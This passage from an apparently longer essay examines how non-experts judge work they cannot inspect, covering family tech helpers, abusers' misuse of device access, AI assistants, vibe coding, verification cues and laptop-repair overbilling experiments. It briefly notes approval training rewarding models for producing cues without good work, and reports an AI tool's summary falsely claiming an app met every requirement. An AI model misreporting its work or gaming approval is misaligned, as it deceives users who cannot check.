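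**Answering for bad work.** A helper who lets down a relative has to answer to the family. One helper in Poole and colleagues' study hated being volunteered by a parent to help her friends, because if the repair failed, "my mom will be disgraced". This pressure depends on someone noticing the failure, and it may give a helper a reason to keep quiet about a fault that nobody else can see. Kraemer, Seymour and Flechais note that informal carers, unlike professional ones, are not bound by regulation or codes of practice. An outside body is therefore unlikely to notice the fault either.

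*Informal Support Networks*, by Nthala and Flechais (2018), reports that "survival/outcome bias" affects security at home, based on 65 interviews and a survey of 1,128 people. People with this bias take the absence of a known disaster as evidence that their precautions work. For example, an aunt who has gone three years without a break-in that she knows of would credit her nephew, when she may only have been lucky. Nthala and Flechais also found that people look for continuity of care when they seek security help. A regular helper remembers what he did last time, but he may also keep repeating the same mistake, with nobody else checking the router.

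Checking can also offend the helper. Two helpers described people standing over them as they worked, apparently afraid that they would steal a part or look through private files, and both disliked it. A seeker can reasonably watch a stranger from a repair shop, but if she watches her nephew, he may think she does not trust him. She would not understand most of what she saw anyway.

**Competence.** This premise has the least support. None of these studies tested whether the helpers' work was correct. Families chose helpers for reasons such as a college major, a long-standing interest or a willingness to come over. Some of these reasons are weak evidence of skill, and an electrical engineering student probably knows more about routers than the average relative. But the helpers in Poole and colleagues' study said that as adults they struggled to keep up with new hardware and software, while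 their reputations lasted. The Swedish survey found that people who met their families more often thought the help was better, but seeing a relative more often probably doesn't mean that he knows more about encryption.

Weak evidence that a helper is competent may not matter much for an ordinary fault. If the printer still doesn't print, the person who asked for help will find out the same afternoon and can ask someone else. The argument for relying on a lasting relationship is weakest for security settings and backups, where the relationship gives the nephew no feedback and his aunt has no reason to complain. She would do better to trust him to try hard and to admit when he is unsure, and to judge his skill at each job separately.

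### When the trusted person is the threat

Relying on a warm expert also means giving that person access. A helper may know the passwords, own the phone contract or administer every device in the house. Security designers have often ignored how such a person could misuse that access. Levy and Schneier (2020), in *Privacy threats in intimate relationships*, cite a review of 40 smart-home security studies that covered 29 kinds of attacker but almost entirely left out domestic abusers.

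For *A Stalker's Paradise* (2018), Freed, Palmer and colleagues held focus groups in New York City with 39 survivors of intimate partner abuse and interviewed 50 professionals who work with survivors. Twenty participants described abusers who had bought the victim's devices, and 27 described abusers who controlled the victim's accounts, often through a shared phone plan. When they accepted the phone or joined the plan, several survivors had not realized how much it would let the abuser see. Twenty-eight participants said that victims had given their partner passwords while the relationship was still good, to show that they could be trusted.

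Most of these attacks needed little technical skill. Freed and colleagues describe a "UI-bound adversary", a person who logs in as a legitimate user and does harm through the ordinary screens and menus. One survivor had kept a journal of the abuse on her device. Her partner said he needed to update the device, forced her to give him the password and deleted the journal. Updating a device is routine, so it could serve as a pretext.

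The study does not show how often helpers become abusers. The researchers recruited survivors at centers that serve them, all 39 were women, and many of the abusers were partners who paid the bills but were not the household's computer expert. It does show that the knowledge of a partner's life that makes someone a good warm expert can also make him dangerous. Abusers used it to guess passwords and answer security questions. At least seven survivors said the abuser always got in, whatever they did and whatever new accounts they opened.

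Later research found the same thing with money. Bellini's *Paying the Price* uses reports from 158 survivors and 16 financial advocates to describe how abusive partners use technology to monitor, restrict and sabotage survivors' finances. A grandson who pays his grandfather's bills online has much the same access as some of these partners, and if the grandfather cannot log in, he is unlikely to notice misuse.

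Less extreme intrusions are common. Levy and Schneier cite a survey in which 31% of participants admitted to looking through someone else's phone without permission in the past year. They point out that the law offers virtually no remedy for intrusions short of abuse, often because it assumes that caretakers want what is best for the people they care for. The argument for trusting a warm expert starts from the same assumption.

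People who stop trusting the household's expert may have nobody else to ask. Earlier work had found that survivors of intimate partner violence had few places to get expert computer help, so in *Is my phone hacked?* Freed, Havron and colleagues evaluated a way to provide it. A cold expert has a clear advantage for these survivors, because a stranger has no part in the relationship.

### Whether an AI assistant is a warm expert

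Older adults can now put the same questions to an AI assistant, though many still ask a person first. In *Helping the Helper*, Sharifi, Shomee and colleagues (2026) invited older adults to send them any question that came up about a phone or tablet. At first, each participant sent only about one a week. Many said they usually tried relatives or trusted helpers first and wrote to the researchers only if the problem remained. The team then recruited helpers as well and collected 57 questions from 27 people aged 60 to 87.

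Twenty-four of the 57 lacked essential information. One woman wrote that her phone had "blown up so huge" that she could not move it, but did not name the app or say what she had been doing. A relative might guess what she meant or pick up the phone and look. Sharifi and colleagues had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, ask follow-up questions, rephrase the request and suggest a solution. Rephrasing raised the accuracy of automated solutions from 35% to 69%. Newer models would probably do better.

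The researchers then asked 34 older adults whether they could follow the suggested solutions. They answered yes or maybe for 94.7% of the solutions, but they saw only those that expert raters had already marked as correct. The result suggests that the solutions were clear. It does not show whether the participants would have recognized a wrong solution, which might have been just as easy to follow.

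An AI assistant meets some of the four premises better than others. It probably does best on competence, since a current model is likely to know more about routers than most nephews. It knows less about the user than a nephew would unless she tells it, and she may not know what to mention. *Navigating Privacy and Trust* (LaRubbio, Grba and Freed, 2025) notes that older adults want assistants to learn their preferences, but that this requires collecting more personal data. It also cites a study in which older adults discussed whom an assistant should work for as they age. They wanted it to protect their control for as long as possible and to share more with others if their health declined. A nephew can have divided loyalties too, but his aunt knows the people he might tell, while she may know very little about the company behind the assistant.

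An assistant's goodwill is harder to establish. Developers train assistants to be helpful, but this doesn't give the aunt the kind of evidence she has from knowing a relative for 30 years. An assistant also has no standing in the family to lose. If its advice leaves her router open to attack, she can stop using it or complain to the company, but only if she discovers the problem.

Even so, there is a fair case for calling an AI assistant a warm expert. It mediates as Bakardjieva described when it turns a general rule about routers into instructions for one model. It is also available at any hour, and *Older Adults Learning Digital Skills Together* (Korpela, Pajula and Hänninen, 2023) warns that people without a friend or relative to rely on may get no help at all. Seekers who kept quiet to save a helper's time might ask an assistant the same question six times. According to LaRubbio and colleagues,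 some older adults also see AI as a way to get help with subjects they would not want to raise with family, such as drug use or dementia. Chattopadhyay and Mubashshira hold that care is an activity, and if so, a helper can do caring work without a caring disposition.

But those two authors class chatbots as self-reliant support, along with online search and paper password notebooks, rather than as personal helpers. Bakardjieva's definition also requires a close personal relationship, and most of the argument for trusting without checking depends on that relationship. A friendly assistant could lead people to assume it has a relative's goodwill and accountability without evidence of either. "Cold expert that is always available" seems a more accurate description, though a less appealing one.

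Many older users are already cautious. A participant in *We need to avail ourselves of GenAI to enhance knowledge distribution* (2025) would ask a doctor before asking an AI and took what the AI said "with a grain of salt". *Bridging the Cognitive Gap* (2026) describes a well-educated group of older adults who nearly all used the internet daily but seldom used chatbots. After a short program that combined an accessible chatbot with lessons on how it worked, they understood it better and began to match their trust to its performance. They did not come to trust it deeply, which may be the right outcome. Matching trust to performance is easier when a wrong answer is obvious, as when a printer still doesn't print after the user follows the advice.

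An assistant could also help the aunt explain the problem to her nephew. Sharifi and colleagues showed 48 younger adults the older adults' questions in both the original wording and the AI's, again using only rephrasings that experts had judged faithful. The younger adults said they understood 93.7% of the rephrased questions and 65.8% of the originals. The aunt would keep a helper who knows her and has to face her afterwards, and he would get a clearer account of the problem. He would still have to know about remote access, or think to ask the assistant about it.

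## The signs people use to decide whether work is good

The aunt has to judge both her router and her nephew by what she can observe. The Wi-Fi works in every room. Her nephew spent an hour on the job, explained each step and sounded sure of himself. A neighbor says he did a good job on her router. Each of these is a verification cue, an observable sign that a principal treats as evidence of the quality of work they cannot inspect.

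Cues come from four places:

- The result, such as a program that runs or a car that no longer makes a noise.
- The process, such as the steps an agent shows and the explanations that come with them.
- The agent, including apparent confidence, credentials and price.
- Other people, through their reviews and recommendations.

Most principals have several signs to go on. A small shop owner who asks an AI for a booking page might try the page, read the AI's summary of how it built it, notice how confident the summary sounds, and remember that a friend recommended the tool.

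### How much a cue is worth

A cue is evidence of good work only if it appears more often with good work than with bad. Bayes' rule, the standard rule in probability for updating a belief, gives its exact worth:

posterior odds = prior odds × P(cue if good) / P(cue if bad)

The odds are the probability that the work is good divided by the probability that it is bad, so an 80% chance of good work means odds of 4 to 1. The prior odds are the odds before the principal sees the cue, and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards. The fraction is a likelihood ratio, like the one Holmström's machine owner could use to judge a repairman's effort.

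Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80% of software jobs are good, and that the program works in 95% of good jobs and 60% of bad ones. The program is then about 1.58 times as likely to work if the job is good as if it is bad (the likelihood ratio). Out of 100 jobs, 76 good ones and 12 bad ones produce a working program, so about 86% of the jobs with working programs are good. Someone who was 80% sure the job was good before running the program should be only slightly more sure after seeing it work.

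A program that fails is much stronger evidence. Four good jobs and eight bad ones fail, so the chance that a failing job is good drops to 33%. Running the program is useful mainly because it catches some of the bad work.

The formula also depends on what "good" means. Working Wi-Fi in the bedroom is conclusive if "good" means that the signal reaches the bedroom. But if "good" means that the nephew switched off remote access, the Wi-Fi works just as often whether he did or not, so the likelihood ratio is 1. An aunt who thought there was a 70% chance that he had switched it off should still put the chance at 70% after a year of perfect reception.

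Several cues together can be better evidence than one, but their ratios multiply only if each cue adds new information. Opening the same web page twice adds almost nothing, because nearly all the bad jobs that passed the first time will pass again. If 95% of the good jobs that passed the first test also pass a different, harder one, but only 20% of the bad ones do, then passing both raises the probability of good work from 86% to about 97%.

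The lay principal's main difficulty is that she doesn't know how often good and bad work show a given cue. She may have a fair idea of the rate for good work, since most of the work she has been happy with showed the cue, but she is much less likely to know the rate for bad work. To learn that, she would have to find out which jobs were bad, and the bad jobs that matter are the ones that seemed fine. A cue is also less useful when an agent can easily produce it without doing good work, and training a model on people's approval may reward the model for doing this.

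### Judging software by running it

People who direct coding agents show how these cues work in practice, because many of them cannot read the code they asked for. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who co-founded OpenAI, coined the term "vibe coding" in February 2025 for making software by describing it to an AI without reading the code. He judged the result mainly by running it, and pasted any error messages back into the chat. Unlike many of these users, he could have read the code, and he recommended the method for "throwaway weekend projects".

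Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe (2026), in *From Prompting to Verification*, surveyed 162 vibe coders: 54 people with no programming background, 54 novices and 54 professionals. The participants rated statements about their habits and about the code from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). These are some of the median ratings:

| Statement, in short | Non-developers | Novices | Professionals |
|---|---|---|---|
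| AI code looks correct but hides deeper problems | 4 | 3 | 3.5 |
| I usually run the code once to see if it works | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| I ask the AI to find or fix its own mistakes | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| After an error, I prompt again instead of debugging by hand | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| I sometimes give up because I can't understand the code | 4 | 3 | 2 |

Only the last two rows differ significantly between groups. Professionals and non-developers were equally aware that AI code can be fragile and equally likely to test it by running it. But about 45% of professionals said they always check AI code before using it, and the only people who said they never do were non-developers.

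Fawzy and colleagues call this a possible "perception-action gap", in which people know about a risk but can't act on it. In the formula, general awareness lowers the prior odds but does not change the likelihood ratio. Someone who believes that 60% of jobs are good, instead of 80%, should be about 70% sure that a program that works is good, instead of 86%. This makes her equally cautious about every program that works, so it does not help her decide which ones to refuse.

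Practice seemed to matter more than being a professional. When Fawzy and colleagues accounted for how long and how much people had used AI tools, and how much they coded without them, being a professional no longer predicted checking. People who coded more without AI checked more often. These influences are hard to separate in a survey of this size, since coding without AI is much of what makes someone a professional, and 46% of the non-developers never did it.

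All three groups tended to agree that they test or review AI code carefully, but these are self-reports, and people may not all mean the same thing by it. A professional who agrees may have read the code, while a non-developer may have clicked every button.

Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe (2025) collected 518 accounts of vibe coding from 101 blogs, articles and other practitioner sources for *Vibe Coding in Practice*, an earlier review with a similar weakness. Many of the people in these accounts skipped testing, used the output unchanged, or asked the AI to check its own work. But the researchers looked specifically for accounts of minimal review and excluded experienced developers who had applied careful oversight, so the review shows what skipped checks look like but can't show how common they are.

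### What people test when someone is watching

For *Exploring Student-AI Interactions in Vibe Coding*, Geng, Mulla and colleagues (2025) gave 19 students an hour to build a budgeting app with Replit, a website that turns descriptions into software and hides the code by default. Nine students came from an introductory programming class and ten from an advanced one. The researchers recorded and labeled everything the students did on screen.

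About 64% of the students' actions were on the running app, 21% were prompts and only 7% involved code or logs. When using the app, students nearly always tried ordinary things, such as entering a normal expense. Of 1,164 such actions, 26 (about 2%) tested an edge case, an unusual or invalid input such as a negative number or an empty field. No student wrote a unit test, a short program that automatically checks one piece of the code.

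Edge cases are often the harder tests that the formula favors, because careless software tends to handle normal inputs and fail on odd ones. The students may have known this, since even the introductory course taught edge-case testing. Geng and colleagues suggest that many never reached edge cases because ordinary features kept breaking. With more time, they might have tested more widely. The students had some programming training, so people with none might test less.

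Both groups could see that a button was broken, but the advanced students could more often say which part of the code might be responsible. Prompts that gave the AI little information, such as a complaint that the buttons did nothing, made up an average of 29% of the introductory students' prompts, compared with 8% of the advanced students'.

### A teacher tests her own app

*Vibe Coding with Google AI Studio Case Study* (Mancas and Mancas, 2026) gives a non-programmer's own account. Cristina Mancas, a primary school teacher in Bucharest, wanted an app to manage school trips. She wrote most of a long description in Romanian, and her co-author Christian Mancas, a database specialist, added four technical requirements. Google AI Studio built the app in about seven minutes, and the two of them spent more than 24 hours testing it. Meanwhile, Christian built his own version for comparison in about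 four hours.

The app impressed them at first glance. The Romanian was excellent, and the sample data was plausible and included real schools and tourist sites. Google AI Studio also produced a summary stating that the app met all the requirements, including a rule that every pupil must be at least six and born after 2013.

The tests found several faults:

- The calendar did not offer birth dates before 2013, but a user could type in any date, including one in the future.
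- When a user corrected a birth date, the app did not update the child's age.
- The app let them move a class trip from 2026 to the first year of the common era.
- One table had lost a heading, so the remaining headings stood over the wrong columns.

The summary was a process cue, and a principal who relied on it would have believed that the age rule worked. A quick test with the calendar would have supported that belief. Typing a date by hand was the kind of edge-case test that the students in Geng and colleagues' study rarely tried.

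Cristina could find such faults without reading code because she knew what the answers should be. A teacher knows, for example, that a child born next year cannot be in her class. She tested how the app behaved and left the database design to Christian, who found it almost entirely sound. Neither job included checking security, although a real version would hold children's names and birth dates.

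Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) suggests that this kind of knowledge matters more widely. The company used a model to classify about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, its coding agent. The model rated how well each user seemed to understand the subject of the task, such as accounting or law, rather than how well they could program. Sessions with apparent novices reached "verified success" 15% of the time, compared with 28–33% for users rated intermediate or higher. In sessions that produced code, people outside software jobs succeeded nearly as often as people in them (29% and 34%).

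The measure of success relies on cues, however. A session counted as a verified success if the model judged that the user had got what they wanted and found at least one firm sign of it, such as passing tests, saved changes or the user's explicit approval. A session in which a shop owner approved an insecure booking page could therefore count as a success. The expertise rating also took account of what users asked Claude to verify, so asking for more checks could both make a user look more expert and produce more signs of success. The figures are better evidence that knowing the subject helps people get what they asked for than that it helps them detect hidden faults.

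Hidden faults seem to be common. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (Jha, Anand and colleagues, 2026) cites an audit of 200 vibe-coded applications in which more than 90% had at least one security vulnerability. Some of these vulnerabilities may have been minor. But most of the applications presumably ran, so the fact that an application runs is very weak evidence that it is secure. The paper also cites research in which developers who used AI assistants wrote less secure code and felt more confident about its security.

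### What people who can read code look at

Professionals can also read the work. Huang, Reyna and colleagues (2025), in *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control*, watched 13 experienced developers use coding agents and surveyed 99 more. The developers planned the work, gave the agent a few steps at a time and tested the results. Nine of the 13 used an agent to write code in their own field, and all nine carefully reviewed every change.

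Three others, working on unfamiliar tasks, did not necessarily review the code but watched the agent's decisions and the program's output instead. So even professionals judged the work by its result and process when they worked outside their own field, though they did it better than most lay principals could. One used a debugger (a tool for stepping through a running program) to trace a fault, and two refused to let the agent install software packages it had proposed.

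Programmers sometimes judge code without reading all of it. Sarkar and Drosos (2025), in *Vibe coding*, analyzed over eight hours of video of skilled programmers who said they were vibe coding. The programmers skimmed the code, looking for particular function names and for comments in which the model described its own code. Their editing tools marked additions in green and deletions in red, and they sometimes accepted or rejected a change based on the size and shape of the colored blocks. One accepted a large set of changes within two seconds. When the product was a diagram, they mostly judged it by how it looked.

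An expert can get more from some cues than a novice can. A programmer who knows roughly how long a change should be will notice when it is ten times longer, while a shop owner would see only a lot of green lines. The model's own comments are less reliable, because the model also wrote the code and could be wrong in both. Sarkar and Drosos did not measure how many errors the programmers missed, so their speed may have reflected skill, overconfidence or both.

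Both studies date from 2025, and some experts, such as OpenAI's Daniel Selsam, now read much less.

### Approving and interrupting agents

Coding agents can ask for permission before actions such as running a command that deletes files. This request is a process cue that comes before any damage, so it could be more useful than a cue that comes afterwards, depending on how well the person can judge the command.

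According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of permission requests. Anthropic cited the figure while arguing for an automatic check to replace most of these requests, and interpreted it as a sign that many users approve without looking. The approval rate alone cannot show this, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of requests if 97% of the commands were harmless.

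Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. A plan is usually in ordinary language and describes what the agent intends to do, so a person can compare it with what they wanted, while a command may be a line of symbols whose effects only a programmer would recognize. But users may also reject a plan because they changed their minds or prefer another approach, so the 39% rejection rate doesn't mean that they found faults in 39% of plans.

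People also change how they supervise as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of them. Among users with around 750 sessions the share was over 40%. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns among new users to about 9% among experienced ones. (A turn is one stretch of work by the agent.)

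Anthropic thinks experienced users stop approving each step and instead watch for trouble. Both trends fit this interpretation, but the people who reach 750 sessions may always have been different from those who give up after 20. Users most often interrupted to correct the agent or supply missing technical context (32% of interruptions). Another 17% of interruptions came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, which a user could notice without understanding the code. Neither set of figures separates people who can program from people who cannot.

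Stanford researchers analyzed conversations with Claude from April and May 2026, covering a broader range of work, according to Anthropic's (2026) report on outside research using its data. In nearly three-quarters of the conversations, people set the direction while Claude assisted, and they usually adapted the output before using it. They varied in how much of the output they understood. More than half of the conversations involved tasks that affect other people or are hard to undo, with legal and financial questions prominent among them. A person can therefore direct an AI on an important task without being able to tell whether it did the task correctly.

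### Explanations and confident wording

An explanation lets a lay principal follow reasoning she could not have produced herself. This helps her judge the work only if explanations of wrong answers look different to her from explanations of right ones.

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (a 2024 preprint of an article published in 2025), Steyvers and colleagues asked people to read a language model's explanation of its answer and estimate how likely the answer was to be correct. People tended to overestimate that likelihood. Longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate, and their confidence also changed with how certain the wording sounded.

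The researchers then tested a rule for choosing the wording. A language model can assign a probability p to its own answer, and this tends to be higher when the answer is right. With two thresholds, θ₁ and θ₂, the rule is:

- if p is at or below θ₁, show an explanation that sounds unsure
- if p is between θ₁ and θ₂, show one that sounds moderately confident
- if p is above θ₂, show one that sounds sure

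This brought people's confidence closer to the model's and helped them tell right answers from wrong ones. The formula shows why. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a model sounds sure in 90% of its right answers and 85% of its wrong ones. The likelihood ratio is about 1.06, so someone who was 80% confident that an answer was right should become 81% confident when the model sounds sure. If the rule changed the shares to 80% and 30%, the ratio would be 2.7 and that person should become 91% confident.

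*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* tested the rule by simulation. The researchers kept only the ratings in which a participant had happened to see the wording the rule would have chosen. People who knew about the rule might have learned to rely on the wording more. Using the rule requires a model whose probabilities are informative and a developer willing to let the product sound unsure.

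In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), people judged whether claims were true. Without help, they had little confidence. With retrieved passages, AI explanations or both, their average confidence was above 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, both when they were right and when they were wrong, so confidence was weak evidence of being right. People who read only the AI explanations were less confident than people who read retrieved passages, which suggests that an explanation doesn't always persuade more than other evidence does. The time people took was also only weakly related to their accuracy, with a correlation of about 0.1.

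*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) compared four explanation conditions on a census dataset and a student dataset. It found no evidence that the type of explanation substantially changed how well people's confidence matched their accuracy, though the match was better on the census data. This fits badly with both the simple claim that more persuasive explanations make people's judgment worse and the hope that a better style of explanation would fix it. People's ability to judge the subject may matter more than the type of explanation they get.

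### Lay ratings of medical and legal advice

Medical and legal advice are useful tests because experts can judge whether the advice is sound, while most people who receive it cannot. *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024) describes an experiment in which participants rated answers to medical questions from doctors and an AI. The researchers had divided the AI's answers into high and low accuracy.

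Participants could not reliably tell the AI's answers from the doctors'. On average, they rated even the low-accuracy AI answers slightly higher than the doctors' on qualities such as validity, completeness and trustworthiness, though the difference was not statistically significant. A patient who relied on how valid an answer seemed would have had little protection against the inaccurate ones. The high-accuracy answers scored significantly higher than the doctors' on most measures, so the ratings may have reflected some real differences in quality, or just a writing style that people liked.

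*Objection Overruled! Lay People can Distinguish Large Language Models from Lawyers* (2024) reports that participants were more willing to act on legal advice from a language model than from a lawyer when they did not know who had written it. In a separate experiment, lay people could tell the two apart, so the preference did not arise simply because people could not notice any difference.

Participants may have preferred the model's advice because it was harder to read and they took complexity for quality. It averaged 72 on Lix, a readability measure that rises with longer sentences and words, compared with 57 for the lawyers' advice. The researchers could not test this explanation because they had not matched the two for complexity or length, since forcing either writer into a fixed style would have distorted the advice. Preferring the model may also have been sensible, as willingness to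 act on advice does not measure whether the advice is right.

Both experiments used models from 2024 or earlier, and current models make fewer mistakes. This improves the prior odds in the formula, so a reader who trusts every answer will be right more often. But it doesn't help her recognize the remaining wrong answers, which may be just as well written.

### Price, credentials and other people

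Cues about the agent, such as qualifications and price, work in the same way. A qualification is good evidence if it covers the job and people who do bad work seldom have it. Price can mislead badly. For example, one helper's reputation grew when he began charging $100 an hour to discourage requests.

Other people's opinions can draw on more experience than one principal has. If a program crashes once a month, a single user may not see a crash in the first week, but some of a thousand reviewers will. Recommendations also influence which agents people try. In Huang and colleagues' survey of 99 experienced developers, 36 said they had started using coding agents out of curiosity after hearing about them from colleagues or influencers.

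But reviewers can report only what they noticed. Suppose 100 of the nephew's other customers say that their Wi-Fi works. This is strong evidence that he can get a household online but no evidence about remote access, because each customer's working Wi-Fi has a likelihood ratio of 1 for that question, and so do all 100 combined. Reviews may still reveal something about a seller's honesty if some customers discover that they were cheated. An opinion about the aunt's router would help only if it came from someone who had looked at the settings and understood them.

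## Whether those signs track quality: experiments in computer repair

Measuring how well a cue tracks quality requires knowing which jobs were done well. The researchers who visited households did not check the work, and a customer collecting a repaired laptop usually can't. Economists have therefore run experiments in which they break the computers themselves. When they plant one fault in an otherwise perfect machine, they know exactly what the repair requires, so anything else on the bill is for work that was unnecessary or never done.

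### A loose part and five emails

*Credence goods markets, online information and repair prices* (Kerschbamer, Neururer and Sutter, 2023) reports the largest of these experiments. The researchers bought 12 identical refurbished laptops, worth about €540 each, and pulled the memory modules slightly out of their slots. Dropping a laptop can also loosen them. A laptop with this fault shows a black screen and beeps in a pattern that customers can look up online. One website listed the memory modules as the first possible cause and the main board, the circuit board that connects the other parts, as the second. A technician who opens the case can see the loose modules at once and push them back in without any spare parts.

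Between November 2015 and July 2016, the researchers approached 119 repair shops in five German cities. They first emailed each shop to say that the owner had dropped the laptop and it would no longer start. When the shop agreed to look at it, they sent one of five versions of a second email, chosen at random. One version added nothing about the fault or the cost. Two included a guess "from the internet", either the right one (memory) or the wrong one (main board). The other two told the shop to go ahead if the repair cost less than a set limit and otherwise to get in touch. The limit was either €50, roughly the cost of fixing a memory problem, or €200, roughly the cost of fixing a main board problem. A helper who did not know which version the shop had received then dropped off the laptop and said as little as possible.

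Three shops declared the laptop beyond repair. The researchers left out two of them, which had provided no service, and kept the third, which had saved the data on an external drive. The other 116 shops fixed the laptop.

| What the second email added | Shops | Average price | Median price | Shops claiming unneeded work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 24 | €38 | €34 | 3 |
| A right guess (memory) | 24 | €45 | €39 | 1 |
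| A €50 limit | 23 | €47 | €42 | 1 |
| A wrong guess (main board) | 22 | €85, or €67 without one bill of €450 | €50 without that bill | 5 |
| A €200 limit | 24 | €87 | €70 | 5 |

Customers who guessed wrong or set the high limit paid much more. Among the shops they went to, 22% claimed to have done work the laptop did not need, compared with 7% of the others. Eight of these ten shops said they had worked on the main board, although only five of the ten customers had mentioned it. One shop charged €199 for soldering a hairline crack when the customer's limit was €200.

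Invented repairs explain only part of the difference. Among shops that did not claim unneeded work, the average charge was still about €68 with the €200 limit, compared with €35 when the customer added nothing. Many shops apparently charged more for pushing the same modules back in.

The right guess did not save money either. Using the averages without the €450 bill, a customer who guesses right with probability q and tells the shop her guess can expect to pay 45q + 67(1 − q) euros. This is at least €45 however good she is at guessing, while customers who said nothing paid €38. The experiment therefore gives no sign that a right guess helps, but it does not show that one is harmful, because the €7 difference could easily be chance.

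This need not conflict with the Swiss finding that physicians and their families had fewer operations, because a physician can often tell whether an operation is necessary. A customer who has looked up a beep knows only which part to suspect, so a shop could still tell her that a module was broken and needed replacing. The €50 limit gave little protection because about a third of the shops charged more than €50 anyway.

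Some customers who gave no guess or limit probably also paid too much. Kerschbamer and colleagues argue that a fair price is the shop's fee for diagnosing a fault, because this fault takes almost no extra time to fix. The fee averaged €36 across the 62 shops for which they found it. Of the shops that received no guess or limit, 42% charged more than €36, which the researchers take as a sign of mistreatment. This is a rough test, because an honest shop with a diagnosis fee of €60 would fail it. Even so, most of these shops charged €36 or less, although the customer probably could not have challenged a higher price.

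Honest mistakes might explain the higher bills, since a technician who read that the main board was broken could waste time on it. To check, the researchers surveyed 30 repair shops in 2022. Twenty-eight said the fault was easy or very easy to diagnose, and 26 said a wrong guess would probably or certainly not lengthen the repair. Shops have some reason to describe themselves as competent, but the €200 limit, which contained no misleading information about the fault, raised prices at least as much as the wrong guess did.

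### When someone else pays

The same three economists had already run a similar experiment in Austria, published in 2016. Boing Boing's *Electronics repair shops overbill for labor when the customer has insurance* (2016) describes how secret shoppers took computers with a bad memory module to 61 shops. They all used the same script, except that half said they had insurance for the repair. A few shops, spread evenly between the two groups, recommended replacing the whole computer.

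Customers who did not mention insurance paid about €70 on average. According to the University of Cologne's *Expensive services for insured customers*, the cost rose by 80% when the shop knew that an insurer was paying, so the bill would be about €126. Most of the increase came from parts the computer did not need and from overcharging for working time. The economists then asked 15 repair shops to choose from five possible reasons why insured customers pay more. Most chose the explanation that these customers care less about keeping the cost down because someone else is paying.

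The insured customer and the customer with a €200 limit had both told the shop they were unlikely to object to a large bill. The customer who wrongly blamed the main board had suggested an expensive repair, and she would probably have believed the shop if it said she needed one. Taxi drivers in Athens also overcharged foreigners more often than they overcharged Greek speakers. Agents seem to respond to how closely they expect the principal to watch them, so a principal who cannot judge the work may still affect it by what she says beforehand.

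A customer who allows €200 reveals something about both how much scrutiny to expect and how much they are willing to pay, so the two effects are hard to separate. Kerschbamer and colleagues doubt that shops simply charged what the customer would accept, since the average bill was far below the limit. But a shop could raise its price without charging the full €200, so some of the increase may have been price discrimination (charging more to customers who seem willing to pay more).

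Signs that a customer would not look closely raised the bill, but a small sign of knowledge did not lower it. In a related German experiment, mentioning a visit to another repairer did not lower the bill either. The practical advice for a lay principal is therefore mostly to keep quiet about insurance, her upper limit and her theory of the fault, unless she knows enough to recognize a false answer.

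### Reviews by customers who could not judge the repair

After the first round, Kerschbamer and colleagues looked up the shops on Yelp and Google. Shops with more bad reviews had charged more, and those with more good reviews had charged less. To test this properly, they predicted the result in advance and took laptops with the same fault to 58 Berlin shops in March and April 2017, each with at least three online reviews. This time the shopper explained that the laptop had fallen and asked for a repair.

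All 58 shops fixed the computer. The 29 with better ratings charged an average of €43.48, and the 29 with worse ratings charged €59.52. The one-sided p-value was 0.05, which means that if ratings were unrelated to price, a difference at least this large in the predicted direction would occur about one time in 20. The evidence is borderline but consistent with the first round.

The result is surprising because a customer whose laptop works again cannot tell whether it needed a new part. Two research assistants each coded about 3,000 reviews of the Berlin shops. Reviewers praised friendliness in 36% of the reviews, competence in 33%, low prices in 26% and successful repairs in 25%. Complaints were rare, but those about unfriendliness and failed repairs affected the star rating most. Kerschbamer and colleagues conclude that shops that treat customers visibly well also tend to do less of the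 cheating that customers can't detect.

A simpler explanation is that customers, who know how much they paid but not what a fair price is, may give cheap shops better reviews without detecting dishonesty. This probably accounts for some of the result. But it does not easily explain why badly rated shops in the first round raised their prices the most when the customer guessed wrong or set a high limit, because a shop that was merely expensive should have charged everyone a high price.

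Yelp uses software to decide which reviews to recommend, based partly on how reliable and active the reviewer seems. It recommended only 23% of the reviews of these shops. Of the rest, 76% gave five stars, compared with 54% of the recommended reviews.

A statistical model of prices accounted for local rents, nearby competitors and whether one person ran the shop. It relates price to the logarithm of the number of reviews, so the first few matter most. It implies that a shop with one positive review that Yelp recommended charged about €12 less than a similar shop with none, while a shop with one positive review that Yelp did not recommend charged about €10 more. Positive reviews on Google, which did not separate trustworthy reviews from the rest, were associated with lower prices, while negative ones had no clear relation to price.

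Shops that arrange fake praise may also be more willing to inflate a bill, which would explain why praise that Yelp hid was a bad sign. But Yelp does not publish its filtering method, and a spokesman admitted that it sometimes hides legitimate reviews. The model also estimates nine effects from only 58 shops, so the size of each effect is uncertain. Language models have since made it easier to write convincing fake reviews, which may now be harder for filters to catch.

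Kerschbamer and colleagues cite a less encouraging study of reputation by Henry Schneider, who took cars to garages undercover and found hardly any evidence that mechanics behaved better when their reputation was at stake. The two findings are compatible, because reviews could help customers find an honest shop even if they don't make dishonest shops reform.

### Why liability works better than a receipt

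The two remedies in the theory of credence goods are verifiability, which lets the customer confirm what the seller did, and liability, which requires the seller to solve the problem. Dulleck and Kerschbamer start from a simple case in which the customer has a small or a big problem and the seller provides a small or a big treatment. The customer is satisfied in three of the four combinations, and she finds out that something went wrong only if she had the big problem but got the small treatment.

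The numbers from a laboratory experiment by Dulleck and colleagues show how each remedy is meant to work. The buyer is equally likely to have a small problem or a big one, and solving it is worth 10 points to the buyer. The small treatment costs the seller 2 points and solves only the small problem, while the big treatment costs 6 and solves either. The seller sets a price for each treatment before knowing which problem the buyer has. If they do not trade, each gets 1.6 points.

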